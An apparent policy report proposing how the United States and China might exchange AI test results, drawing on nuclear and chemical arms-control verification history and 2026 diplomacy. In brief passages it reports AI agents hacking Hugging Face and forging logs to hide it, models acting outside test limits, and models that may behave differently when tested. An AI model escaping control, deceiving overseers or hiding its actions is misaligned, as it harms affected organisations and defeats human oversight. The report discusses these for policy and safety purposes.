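The protocol also protected weapon designs. Lamb warns that a cable near a nuclear explosion picks up an electromagnetic pulse, which would reveal sensitive information about the device. The negotiators therefore required a switch on each cable to cut off any signal unrelated to the yield. The country conducting the test supplied the switch from models that both sides had approved, and the visitors could test it beforehand. The visitors could measure the outside of the device's canister but not look inside. Scientists can also estimate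 a yield from the radioactive debris, but governments usually avoid this method in treaties, partly because the debris reveals how the weapon worked.

The treaty probably did not make Soviet explosions smaller, since the corrected estimates suggest that the Soviet Union had been observing the limit all along. Its clearest effect was that the American government softened its accusations. In its annual report of February 1990, the government stopped alleging "likely" violations and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit.

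Some participants valued the meetings more than the measurements. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, calls the main result "the chance for interpersonal communications with the American nuclear physicists". He is quoted in *Lab-to-Lab*, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' history of cooperation between the two countries' weapons laboratories. His judgement fits Sheehan's argument that technical conversations can build confidence between governments that don't trust each other.

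The experiment also suggests a first step for the United States and China. Seismologists needed explosions of known size before they could compare readings from Nevada and Kazakhstan. AI testers could similarly compare their results on a model that both countries can download. Suppose American and Chinese teams run the same 40 tasks on an open-weight model, and the Americans record 20 successes and the Chinese 12. Because the weights are identical, the difference must come from chance, elicitation, the test equipment or the scoring. If it persisted in repeated runs, each government would know that a Chinese score of 12 might correspond to an American score of about 20. The correction would be rough, since elicitation affects models differently, but the comparison would disclose nothing about either country's secret models.

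### Missile telemetry

During a test flight, a missile broadcasts telemetry, which is radio data about its performance, such as its acceleration and the moment when each stage separates. The United States and the Soviet Union used ships, aircraft and listening stations to intercept each other's telemetry. They used it to estimate how much weight a missile could carry and how many warheads it could release. When the Soviet Union began encrypting more of its telemetry in the 1970s, American officials complained that this made arms limits harder to check.

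The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, banned most encryption of telemetry. It also required each side to give the other recordings of almost every test flight, with the information needed to interpret them. The receiving country could compare the recordings with its own intercepts, so falsifying them would have been risky. The exchange revealed a good deal about how missiles performed, and both governments accepted this because the treaty limited the weight their missiles could carry.

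New START replaced the first treaty in 2011. It didn't limit the weight that missiles could carry, so neither side needed telemetry to check that the other was complying. The two countries continued to exchange it as a gesture of openness, but for no more than five launches each per year. Each country chose which of its own launches to include, and the exchange didn't cover tests of missile-defence interceptors. Either government could therefore withhold data from its most interesting tests. An AI exchange in which each government picked a few models to report would have the same weakness.

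Other parts of New START were more useful for checking. Twice a year each country reported its missiles, bombers, launchers and deployed warheads, and each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. When American inspectors visited a Russian missile base, they chose a missile and counted the warheads on it. The Russians could cover the warheads first, so the inspectors saw how many there were but not what they looked like. Most of the Russian data also stayed secret from the public, because the treaty let the United States publish only the totals that Russia agreed to release.

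### How the New START exchange ended

New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. American officials offered to keep exchanging the twice-yearly data, but Russia refused, and in March the United States stopped sending its own, Fortune (2023) reported. In June the United States also stopped providing telemetry and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors, according to Al Jazeera's *US cuts data sharing with Russia under New START nuclear deal*. Both countries kept announcing missile launches in advance under a separate 1988 agreement. New START expired in February 2026.

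The New START data exchange ended because of a war and a wider breakdown in relations, with each withdrawal leading to another, and not because one side caught the other falsifying its data. American officials thought Russia had probably stayed below the treaty's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads at the end of 2022, but warned that they could not keep checking this adequately without inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. A crisis over Taiwan or a new dispute about distillation could end an AI exchange in the same way, even if both governments had reported honestly.

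It is hard to tell how much the telemetry exchange changed either country's behaviour, because it accompanied limits that both had already accepted. An AI exchange would have no limits to support unless the two governments negotiated them separately. The telemetry exchange after 2011 is therefore the closer comparison, because the recordings no longer helped to enforce a limit.

### Checking a warhead without seeing inside

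Inspectors under New START counted warheads on missiles, but they did not need to confirm that each one was real. A treaty that required countries to dismantle warheads would need that check, because a government could hand over a dummy and keep the real weapon. Inspectors could scan the object with radiation, but the scan would also reveal the weapon's design.

Engineers have tried to solve this problem with an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and releases only an agreed answer, such as yes or no. A typical design puts a radiation detector and a computer in a sealed box with a green light and a red light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed prototypes between 1996 and 2002, and Britain and Norway later built one together. No arms control treaty has used any of them to confirm that a warhead is real.

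One reason is that neither side can easily trust the box. The host country fears that it secretly records the measurements, while the inspectors fear that the host has rigged it to show green. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, argue that information barriers make inspection equipment much more complicated and hard to certify. The three researchers proposed a method that avoids measuring the secret in the first place. It compares an object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine:

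1. Out of the inspectors' sight, the host prepares two identical sets of detectors. They contain tiny droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them.
2. The host preloads both sets with a "negative" of the reference warhead. If neutrons passing through the warhead would produce 1,800 bubbles at a certain spot, the host puts 3,200 there in advance, so that the total will be 5,000.
3. The inspectors choose at random which set to place behind the reference warhead and which to place behind the object they are checking.
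4. A beam of neutrons passes through both. If the two objects match, every spot on both sets ends up with about 5,000 bubbles, and the inspectors see a blank image.

A fake might let through enough neutrons to produce 2,300 bubbles at the same spot instead of 1,800, bringing the total to 5,500. Random variation is only about 70 bubbles, so the inspectors would notice the difference. A blank image would contain no information about the warhead's design.

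A dishonest host could preload one set to match the fake, but it would not know where the inspectors would place that set, so it would have a one in two chance of escaping detection. Glaser (2015) gives the inspectors' confidence as 50% after one round and 95% after five.

The method works in simulations and in the laboratory. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston calculated that it could detect the removal of nuclear material while revealing nothing about the warhead. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes an experiment that could confirm whether two test objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. But no treaty has used the method. It also depends on the reference being a real warhead. Inspectors would have to establish that in another way,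 perhaps by choosing the reference at random from a missile on duty.

AI models are much easier to check than warheads in one respect. Two copies of a model have the same cryptographic fingerprint, so an inspector can compare them in seconds without a neutron beam. But the inspector still needs to know that the reference copy is the model that matters and not a weaker one made for inspections.

Trust in the equipment is harder to establish for AI. The bubble detectors make the secret comparison without electronics, so they contain no program that either side could rig, but an AI model can run only on a computer. The enclaves that Schnabl and colleagues used are a form of information barrier and have the same weakness as the sealed box with two lights.

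### Yearly returns under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to send each other a written report every year, and in 1991 they expanded it. The reports cover high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, vaccine factories and past weapons programmes.

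In 2018 about 80 of some 180 members sent a return, and participation has since risen only to a little over half. A small United Nations office collects the returns and passes them on, but it has no power to check whether they are true. Some countries also keep their returns from the public, so independent researchers can't check those either.

A return that nobody checks can be worth little. The Soviet Union filed returns under the Biological Weapons Convention from the first round in 1987 while secretly running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Those returns neither exposed the programme nor stopped it. Western governments learned much of what they know about it from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. Russia admitted in its 1992 return that the offensive programme had continued until March of that year.

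The returns still give officials a reason to gather the information at home, and another country can ask about a laboratory missing from a return. But they are useful as evidence only when other governments can compare them with something else, such as satellite images, scientific papers or a defector's testimony.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent more than six years negotiating a draft agreement to add inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials said that the draft wouldn't catch cheats and that inspectors could expose the secrets of drug companies and biological defence laboratories. An exchange of AI scores without access to the models would resemble the yearly returns that the convention's members file, and a proposal to add inspections would face the same two objections.

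### The Vienna Document

The Vienna Document, first adopted in 1990, covers conventional armed forces in Europe. The 57 countries of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe agreed to exchange data every year on their troops, major weapons and military plans. These countries include the United States and Russia but not China. They must give at least 42 days' notice of an exercise involving 9,000 or more troops, and invite observers if it involves 13,000. Each country must also accept up to three short-notice inspections a year.

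Other governments could check this information in person and by satellite, and it revealed little about how any weapon worked. For many years the inspections made it harder to secretly prepare a large attack in Europe. But Russia found ways around the rules. Before their Zapad exercise in 2017, Russia and Belarus announced that about 12,700 soldiers would take part, just below the number that would have required observers. Western governments believed the true figure was several times higher. Russia also relied heavily on an exemption for exercises called without warning to the troops.

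In February 2022 Ukraine used the document's procedure for unusual military activity to ask Russia why it was massing troops near the border. Russia did not answer, invaded two weeks later, and has since stopped supplying the yearly data. Satellites had shown the build-up and the United States had publicly warned of an invasion, so the procedure did not fail for lack of information. It failed because asking for an explanation could not stop a government that had already decided to attack.

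The announced figure of 12,700 also suggests how governments might treat a threshold in an AI exchange. If a score of 40% triggered a warning to the rival, testers would be tempted to stop eliciting a model's capabilities at 38%. Reporting every score, and the effort spent obtaining it, would weaken that temptation because the rival would receive the result whether or not it reached the threshold.

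### Hotlines and military talks between the United States and China

The United States has much less experience exchanging information about weapons with China than with Russia. The United States and China have never signed a treaty limiting their nuclear forces, and they do not regularly exchange data on them. Chinese officials have long argued that openness favours the stronger side by revealing its rival's vulnerabilities. China could make the same argument about AI while its models trail American ones. But it submits yearly reports under the Biological Weapons Convention, and its companies publish the weights of models that American testers then examine in detail.

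Direct communication between the United States and China has been unreliable, especially in emergencies. The two countries set up a line between their presidents in 1998. Lim and Kok recount that when American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade the next year, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. The American ambassador spent hours trying to reach someone in authority.

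A telephone line between the two defence ministries, agreed in 2008, did not prevent breaks in contact. In August 2022 China cancelled several regular military talks after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, and the Chinese military refused a call from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. High-level military contacts resumed after the two presidents met that November, but in July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

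*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the record of a workshop that OpenAI helped to organise, discusses why the Chinese military declined Austin's call. Some analysts think the military sees such contacts as a disadvantage and fears they would make provocative American behaviour seem normal. Another explanation is that Chinese officers want to avoid blame, including for bringing bad news to their superiors. If so, a better telephone line wouldn't help, because the difficulty is finding someone willing and authorised to answer.

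Routine messages have sometimes worked better. In September 2024 China gave the United States advance notice before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, and the Pentagon welcomed it. China could plan this message days ahead, and nobody had to admit a mistake to send it. AI test results would also be easier to send on a fixed schedule than during an emergency. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis, although their subject is the proposed line for AI incidents.

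### How AI results compare

The table sets an exchange of AI results beside the older arrangements.

| Exchange | What it covered | Could a rival check it? | What it revealed about design | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Yield of two nuclear explosions | Yes, with its own equipment on site | Little, because the scientists recorded only the yield | Helped the treaty win approval; American accusations softened |
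| Telemetry under START and New START | Missile performance in test flights | Partly, by intercepting the broadcasts | A good deal about missiles | Hard to separate from the treaties' limits |
| Zero-knowledge warhead check | Whether two objects match | Yes, in laboratory trials | Nothing, if it works as intended | None, since no treaty has used it |
| Biological Weapons Convention returns | Laboratories, outbreaks and past programmes | No | Little | Did not stop the Soviet programme |
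| Vienna Document | Troops, weapons and exercises | Yes, through inspections and satellites | Little | Made Europe more open for years; did not prevent the 2022 invasion |
| US-China hotlines | Messages, but no measurements | No | Nothing | Chinese officials often didn't answer in a crisis |
| AI test results (proposed) | A model's performance on dangerous tasks | Only with access to the model or protected hardware | Little from a score, much from transcripts | Unknown |

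The nuclear tests were the easiest to check because they produced a physical signal that nobody could hide. Seismometers in Norway once detected a Soviet explosion of a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 kilometres away. The United States would have known about a large Soviet test even if the Soviet Union hadn't reported it. Testing an AI model sends no signal beyond the building, so a rival can't tell that a test took place, let alone what the score was.

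AI models are also much easier to copy than weapons. Inspectors could count missiles, and a country that destroyed one had one fewer. An AI laboratory can copy a model and retrain the copy, and test results for the original don't cover the retrained version. Shoker and colleagues observe that software spreads easily and is hard to monitor, which is why governments have concentrated on controlling chips. Copying does help testers, because they can run the same AI model thousands of times to reduce the random error in its score, whereas a nuclear test destroys the device.

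Arms control has usually moved far more slowly than AI. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty took 16 years from signature to ratification. Under its protocol, a country that moved a planned test could have to wait 180 days so that the other could prepare its instruments. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August, so a 180-day wait would have lasted longer than GLM-5.2 was the company's best model. The Joint Verification Experiment took about nine months from the two governments' joint statement in December 1987 to the second explosion. Even nine months is longer than most estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models.

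Another difference is that governments controlled the nuclear devices and missiles they measured for each other, while private companies own most frontier models. Washington could promise Beijing a test result and then find that a company objected to sharing it. An exchange is still possible. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors routinely visit privately owned chemical plants, including in the United States and China, and the treaty has rules to protect commercial secrets. Each country had to pass laws requiring its companies to cooperate, and it agreed to inspections by an international body rather than by its rival.

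## What Washington and Beijing have agreed, and who could carry out an exchange

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Bessent had said he expected the two countries to exchange testing practices. Neither government had publicly offered to exchange test results, and no exchange of testing practices or results was publicly known.

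Even if both presidents ordered an exchange of test results tomorrow, each government would struggle to find an office with both the skill to test a model and the authority to share its findings with a rival.

### The Geneva talks of 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, while Joe Biden was president. They issued no joint statement and announced no joint project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American limits on AI chip exports.

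Accounts of the delegations differ. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and that the discussion drifted into politics and trade as a result. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the American delegates were also generalists, from the National Security Council and the State Department. The American leaders specialised in technology policy, but neither delegation came from an institution that tests frontier models.

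In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country's policy depended on the other's. Each president stated a restraint he already thought wise, so neither had to give anything up. The Geneva talks did not continue after Trump returned to office in January 2025.

### From Beijing to Washington

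Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. Geopolitechs noted that the White House had not formally announced the dialogue at that point. However, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails, but that they were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other".

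MacCarthy and Schonander trace the renewed interest in talks to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April. In July, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, and forged logs to cover their tracks. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post said the attack added urgency to the talks. According to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, models from Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot also acted outside the limits of their tests that summer, so both countries had reason to worry about their own models. The Hugging Face attack came too late to explain the May agreement, but it may help explain why the next round of talks concentrated on incidents.

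Before that round, American officials suggested asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks, an anonymous source told Reuters.

On the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington, Bessent discussed trade and AI with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China's commerce ministry called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI, but the Geneva talks had taken place two years earlier. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

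Trump was less enthusiastic in public. On 24 September, hours before he met Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. But the next night the White House announced that the two countries would hold a Super Intelligence Dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported both commitments in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed them but called the talks the China-US AI Dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

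The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

### The incident channel

Neither government has explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel. An attack on a foreign hospital would presumably qualify, but a model that escaped from a test and did no damage might not. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of mid-November, public statements had not specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

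The channel is only for reporting what a model has already done, so it doesn't cover test results suggesting what a model could do. American officials could have used such a channel to tell Beijing about the Hugging Face attack in July, but only after the agents had escaped. Test results from the spring might have shown that OpenAI's models were capable of the attack.

The channel could still make it easier to exchange test results. To use it, each government will have to choose people who understand AI incidents and are allowed to describe them to a rival. The same people could later pass on test results.

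### The November statements

Bessent's speech of 10 November is the closest either government has come to promising an exchange about testing. According to The Straits Times, he said the two sides had agreed on the incident channel, but described the exchange of testing practices as something "we also expect". Chinese accounts of the September agreement and the Shenzhen meeting don't mention testing practices.

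Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The two governments emphasised different things afterwards. Xinhua reported that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control and that the two sides would draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that Trump told NBC both leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition".

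The November session of the dialogue had still not taken place two days before the Shenzhen meeting. Neither government's account of the Shenzhen meeting describes a session, so it may have been late, or officials may have held it without announcing it.

| Subject | Public position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government talks on AI | Both governments agreed; officials met in New York in September |
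| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments agreed; no published rules for using it |
| Human control of military decisions | Bessent reported an agreement; Xi called for human control of AI in general |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump reported an agreement, but no definition |
| Companies sharing information about cyberattacks | American proposal, known from an anonymous source |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent expected it; China has not publicly confirmed it |
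| Exchange of test results | Neither government has publicly proposed it |

### American institutions

Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. The people who know most about testing frontier models have little power over policy, and the officials who make policy lack that knowledge.

CAISI has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the U.S. government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their advanced models, but the agreements are voluntary and CAISI cannot stop a release. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June administration officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations, although it published findings on Chinese models again in July.

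The National Security Agency (NSA) knows more about offensive hacking and wants a major role in assessing frontier models. But it is an intelligence agency, which would make it an awkward partner for Chinese testers. Since April 2024, the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration and national laboratories have tested whether Anthropic's models could help with nuclear and radiological weapons, under Top Secret conditions.

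Bessent leads the talks because they grew out of the trade negotiations that Trump put him in charge of. He has direct access to the president, but the Treasury doesn't usually handle AI policy, and his small staff would have to coordinate all the other agencies.

An executive order in June 2026 began to connect the testers with the security agencies. Under the order, the agencies work with CAISI to create a classified test of hacking ability that determines whether a system counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before a release.

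### Chinese institutions

China's closest equivalent to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), unveiled in February 2025. According to Asia Society, it is a network of existing institutions and does not test models itself. Its members include Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which has tested both American and Chinese models. Another possible partner is the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by the scientist Zeng Yi.

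These institutes can test models, but they cannot decide what the Chinese government will tell Washington. Several ministries would have grounds to seek a role in that decision. The Cyberspace Administration of China requires developers of major language models to undergo security assessments, but it is mainly responsible for online information and data. The industry ministry sets technical standards, while the public security and state security ministries have expertise in cyberattacks. The foreign ministry can represent China in talks but lacks the technical staff to assess a model and the rank to direct the other ministries.

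China has an official document that could help the two countries choose what to test. In September 2025, its national cybersecurity standards committee issued the second version of an AI safety framework. The framework covers loss of control over AI and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also includes a system for grading risks.

The table shows who could do each part of the work.

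| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Test the models | CAISI; Energy Department laboratories for nuclear risks | Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutes |
| Assess security risks | NSA and other security agencies | State security and public security ministries; the military |
| Control releases at home | No agency has general licensing power | Cyberspace Administration of China |
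| Lead the talks | Bessent | He Lifeng in September |

### Why the institutions don't match

Suppose CAISI receives a Chinese test score and wants to know whether the testers let the model run commands. The Shanghai laboratory could answer, but it might first need approval from several ministries. A diplomat could reply sooner but wouldn't know the answer. Chinese testers would face a similar problem if they asked CAISI about a test that the NSA had classified.

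CAISI is a government agency and CnAISDA is a network, so the two governments would also have to decide who can sign results on their behalf. A result from a Chinese institute would be less useful if Beijing could later call it independent research. Asia Society thinks the dialogue could encourage China to concentrate its testing in fewer institutes with more authority, but expects the wider process to take at least one to two years.

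The classified American test is another obstacle. If American officials reported only that a model had fallen below their secret threshold, Chinese officials would not know how dangerous a model could be and still fall below it. The U.S. government keeps the threshold secret because disclosing it could reveal sensitive information about American cyber operations, so an exchange would need separate, unclassified tests.

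The companies that build the models also need a role. Public accounts of the New York meeting describe the participants as officials, not companies. That same week, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked governments at the United Nations Security Council for shared rules. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building ways for governments to verify each other's commitments. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for fast, shared reporting of incidents, Roytburg reported.

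Their support doesn't guarantee that either company would let Washington share its models' test results with Beijing. CAISI's access depends on the companies' cooperation, and a company that feared such disclosures could stop providing unreleased models, which would leave Washington knowing less about American models.

### Safety talks without a bargain

MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the dialogue should consist of regular meetings rather than a negotiation. Specialists from both governments would explain how they test models before release and how they reduce the risks. Each country would adopt whatever it found useful, without waiting for the other to do the same. They take this idea of "parallel" work from Sheehan.

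The parallel approach works well for sharing testing practices but less well for exchanging results. A Chinese tester who learns how to spot a broken task can use the method even if American testers learn nothing in return, but a government that sends its own score will usually want one back. Exchanging results therefore requires at least some bargaining over which models and tests to include.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggests starting with "selective sharing" rather than detailed rules about what each side must disclose. Governments could first share limited information about worrying incidents, including ones that are already public. Sheehan suggests technical exchanges on loss of control and on models that may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Both spoke at a discussion reported by China Daily.

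Others want the talks to produce limits. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, favours safety agreements that would probably constrain Chinese AI development and modestly limit American capabilities. The consultant Paul Triolo wants the governments to define red lines on subjects such as cyberattacks and biosecurity. MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines may become possible once the two sides have built some trust.

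James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thinks arms control is the wrong framework for now. He told the same Brookings audience that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that arms control negotiations would require. Exchanging test results could supply some of that data, so it might help the governments prepare for limits even if they aren't ready to negotiate them.

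### The American lead and the dispute over chips

Trump has repeatedly emphasised winning the AI race. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in September (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne.

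This view allows for safety talks, and Bessent himself leads them. But American officials who consider the lead essential for security will want to know what the United States gains from each result it sends, especially since CAISI can already test most leading Chinese models after their release.

American critics also worry that China will offer safety cooperation in return for advanced chips. They have some reason to, since looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in Washington, according to Roytburg. McGuire disagrees with MacCarthy and Schonander about the purpose of the dialogue, but all three want to keep export controls out of it.

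Three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but the meeting went ahead, and China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026).

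The separation is fragile because the same people handle both subjects. Bessent's department helped draft the new chip restrictions, and He Lifeng oversees China's trade negotiations with the United States. The trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027 unless they extend it.

### Chinese views

Since the Geneva meeting, Chinese officials have asked for talks on AI safety while opposing American export controls. These positions are consistent from Beijing's point of view, because a runaway model could harm both countries, while chip controls hold back only China.

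Scholars at Fudan University (2026) wrote after the Beijing summit that the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI remained promising. Some prominent Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award in computer science, and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University have signed statements with Western scientists on red lines for AI.

According to Asia Times, other Chinese commentators and state media said that Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage. They predicted that Washington would tighten its controls further.

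Chinese researchers have also argued that they cannot properly assess a model without access to it. Officials in Washington can easily read this as a request for sensitive technology. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. In June the U.S. government restricted foreign access to two of the company's models, and in July it still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave access to American models off the agenda.

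### The smallest workable exchange

These conditions rule out an exchange that depends on classified thresholds, Chinese access to closed American models or a new treaty. The two governments could still begin with models and tests that are already public:

1. **Choose the testers.** CAISI and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory are a natural pair, because each has tested models from both countries. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence would be a harder choice, since the United States placed it on a trade blacklist in 2025. Each government would also name one official with authority to approve what the testers send.
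2. **Choose two open-weight models.** One could be American, such as Amazon's Ergo, and the other Chinese, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both teams could download the weights, so no company would have to grant special access.
3. **Agree on a public test.** A public set of hacking tasks would address a danger that worries both governments without revealing the classified American test. The teams would use only published tools and prompts, so that neither gave away a new way to elicit a model's abilities.
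4. **Run the test separately and exchange the records.** Each team would send its scores, settings and transcripts. The transcripts would come from models that both sides already had, which would make them much less sensitive than transcripts from a secret model.
5. **Explain the differences.** The specialists would meet to find the cause of any gap, and then repeat the test.
6. **Exchange one new result each.** Once their scores matched reasonably well, each government would report a score for a model whose weights were not public. The report would include the error range and a description of the elicitation.
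7. **Repeat on a fixed schedule.** The teams could exchange results every three months, even during a dispute over chips.

The fourth step would be more precise than comparing scores from two different tests. Suppose each team gives the same model ten attempts at each of the same 40 tasks. Because the tasks are identical, luck in choosing them can't explain a difference in scores. Luck in the attempts would make the two average scores differ by more than about seven percentage points in at most one comparison in 20. If CAISI measured 50% and the Shanghai laboratory measured 35%, they would have good reason to look for a difference in their methods.

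The first five steps would amount to the exchange of testing practices that Bessent said he expected. Only the sixth step would give either government new information about a model it could not examine itself.

For that step, the United States could report on a closed model already on sale, with the developer's consent. China has fewer closed models, but it could report on a model after its commercial launch and before its weights are published, a gap that lasted 12 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. CAISI would then have an official Chinese score before it could run its own full tests, and it could check the score once the weights came out.

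Chinese testers could not check the American score in the same way, because they could at most query the model's public version. Beijing might therefore ask for more detail about the American test than it gave about its own, or accept the imbalance for the first few rounds.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could begin there by naming the two testing teams and the officials responsible for them, without signing an agreement on test results.
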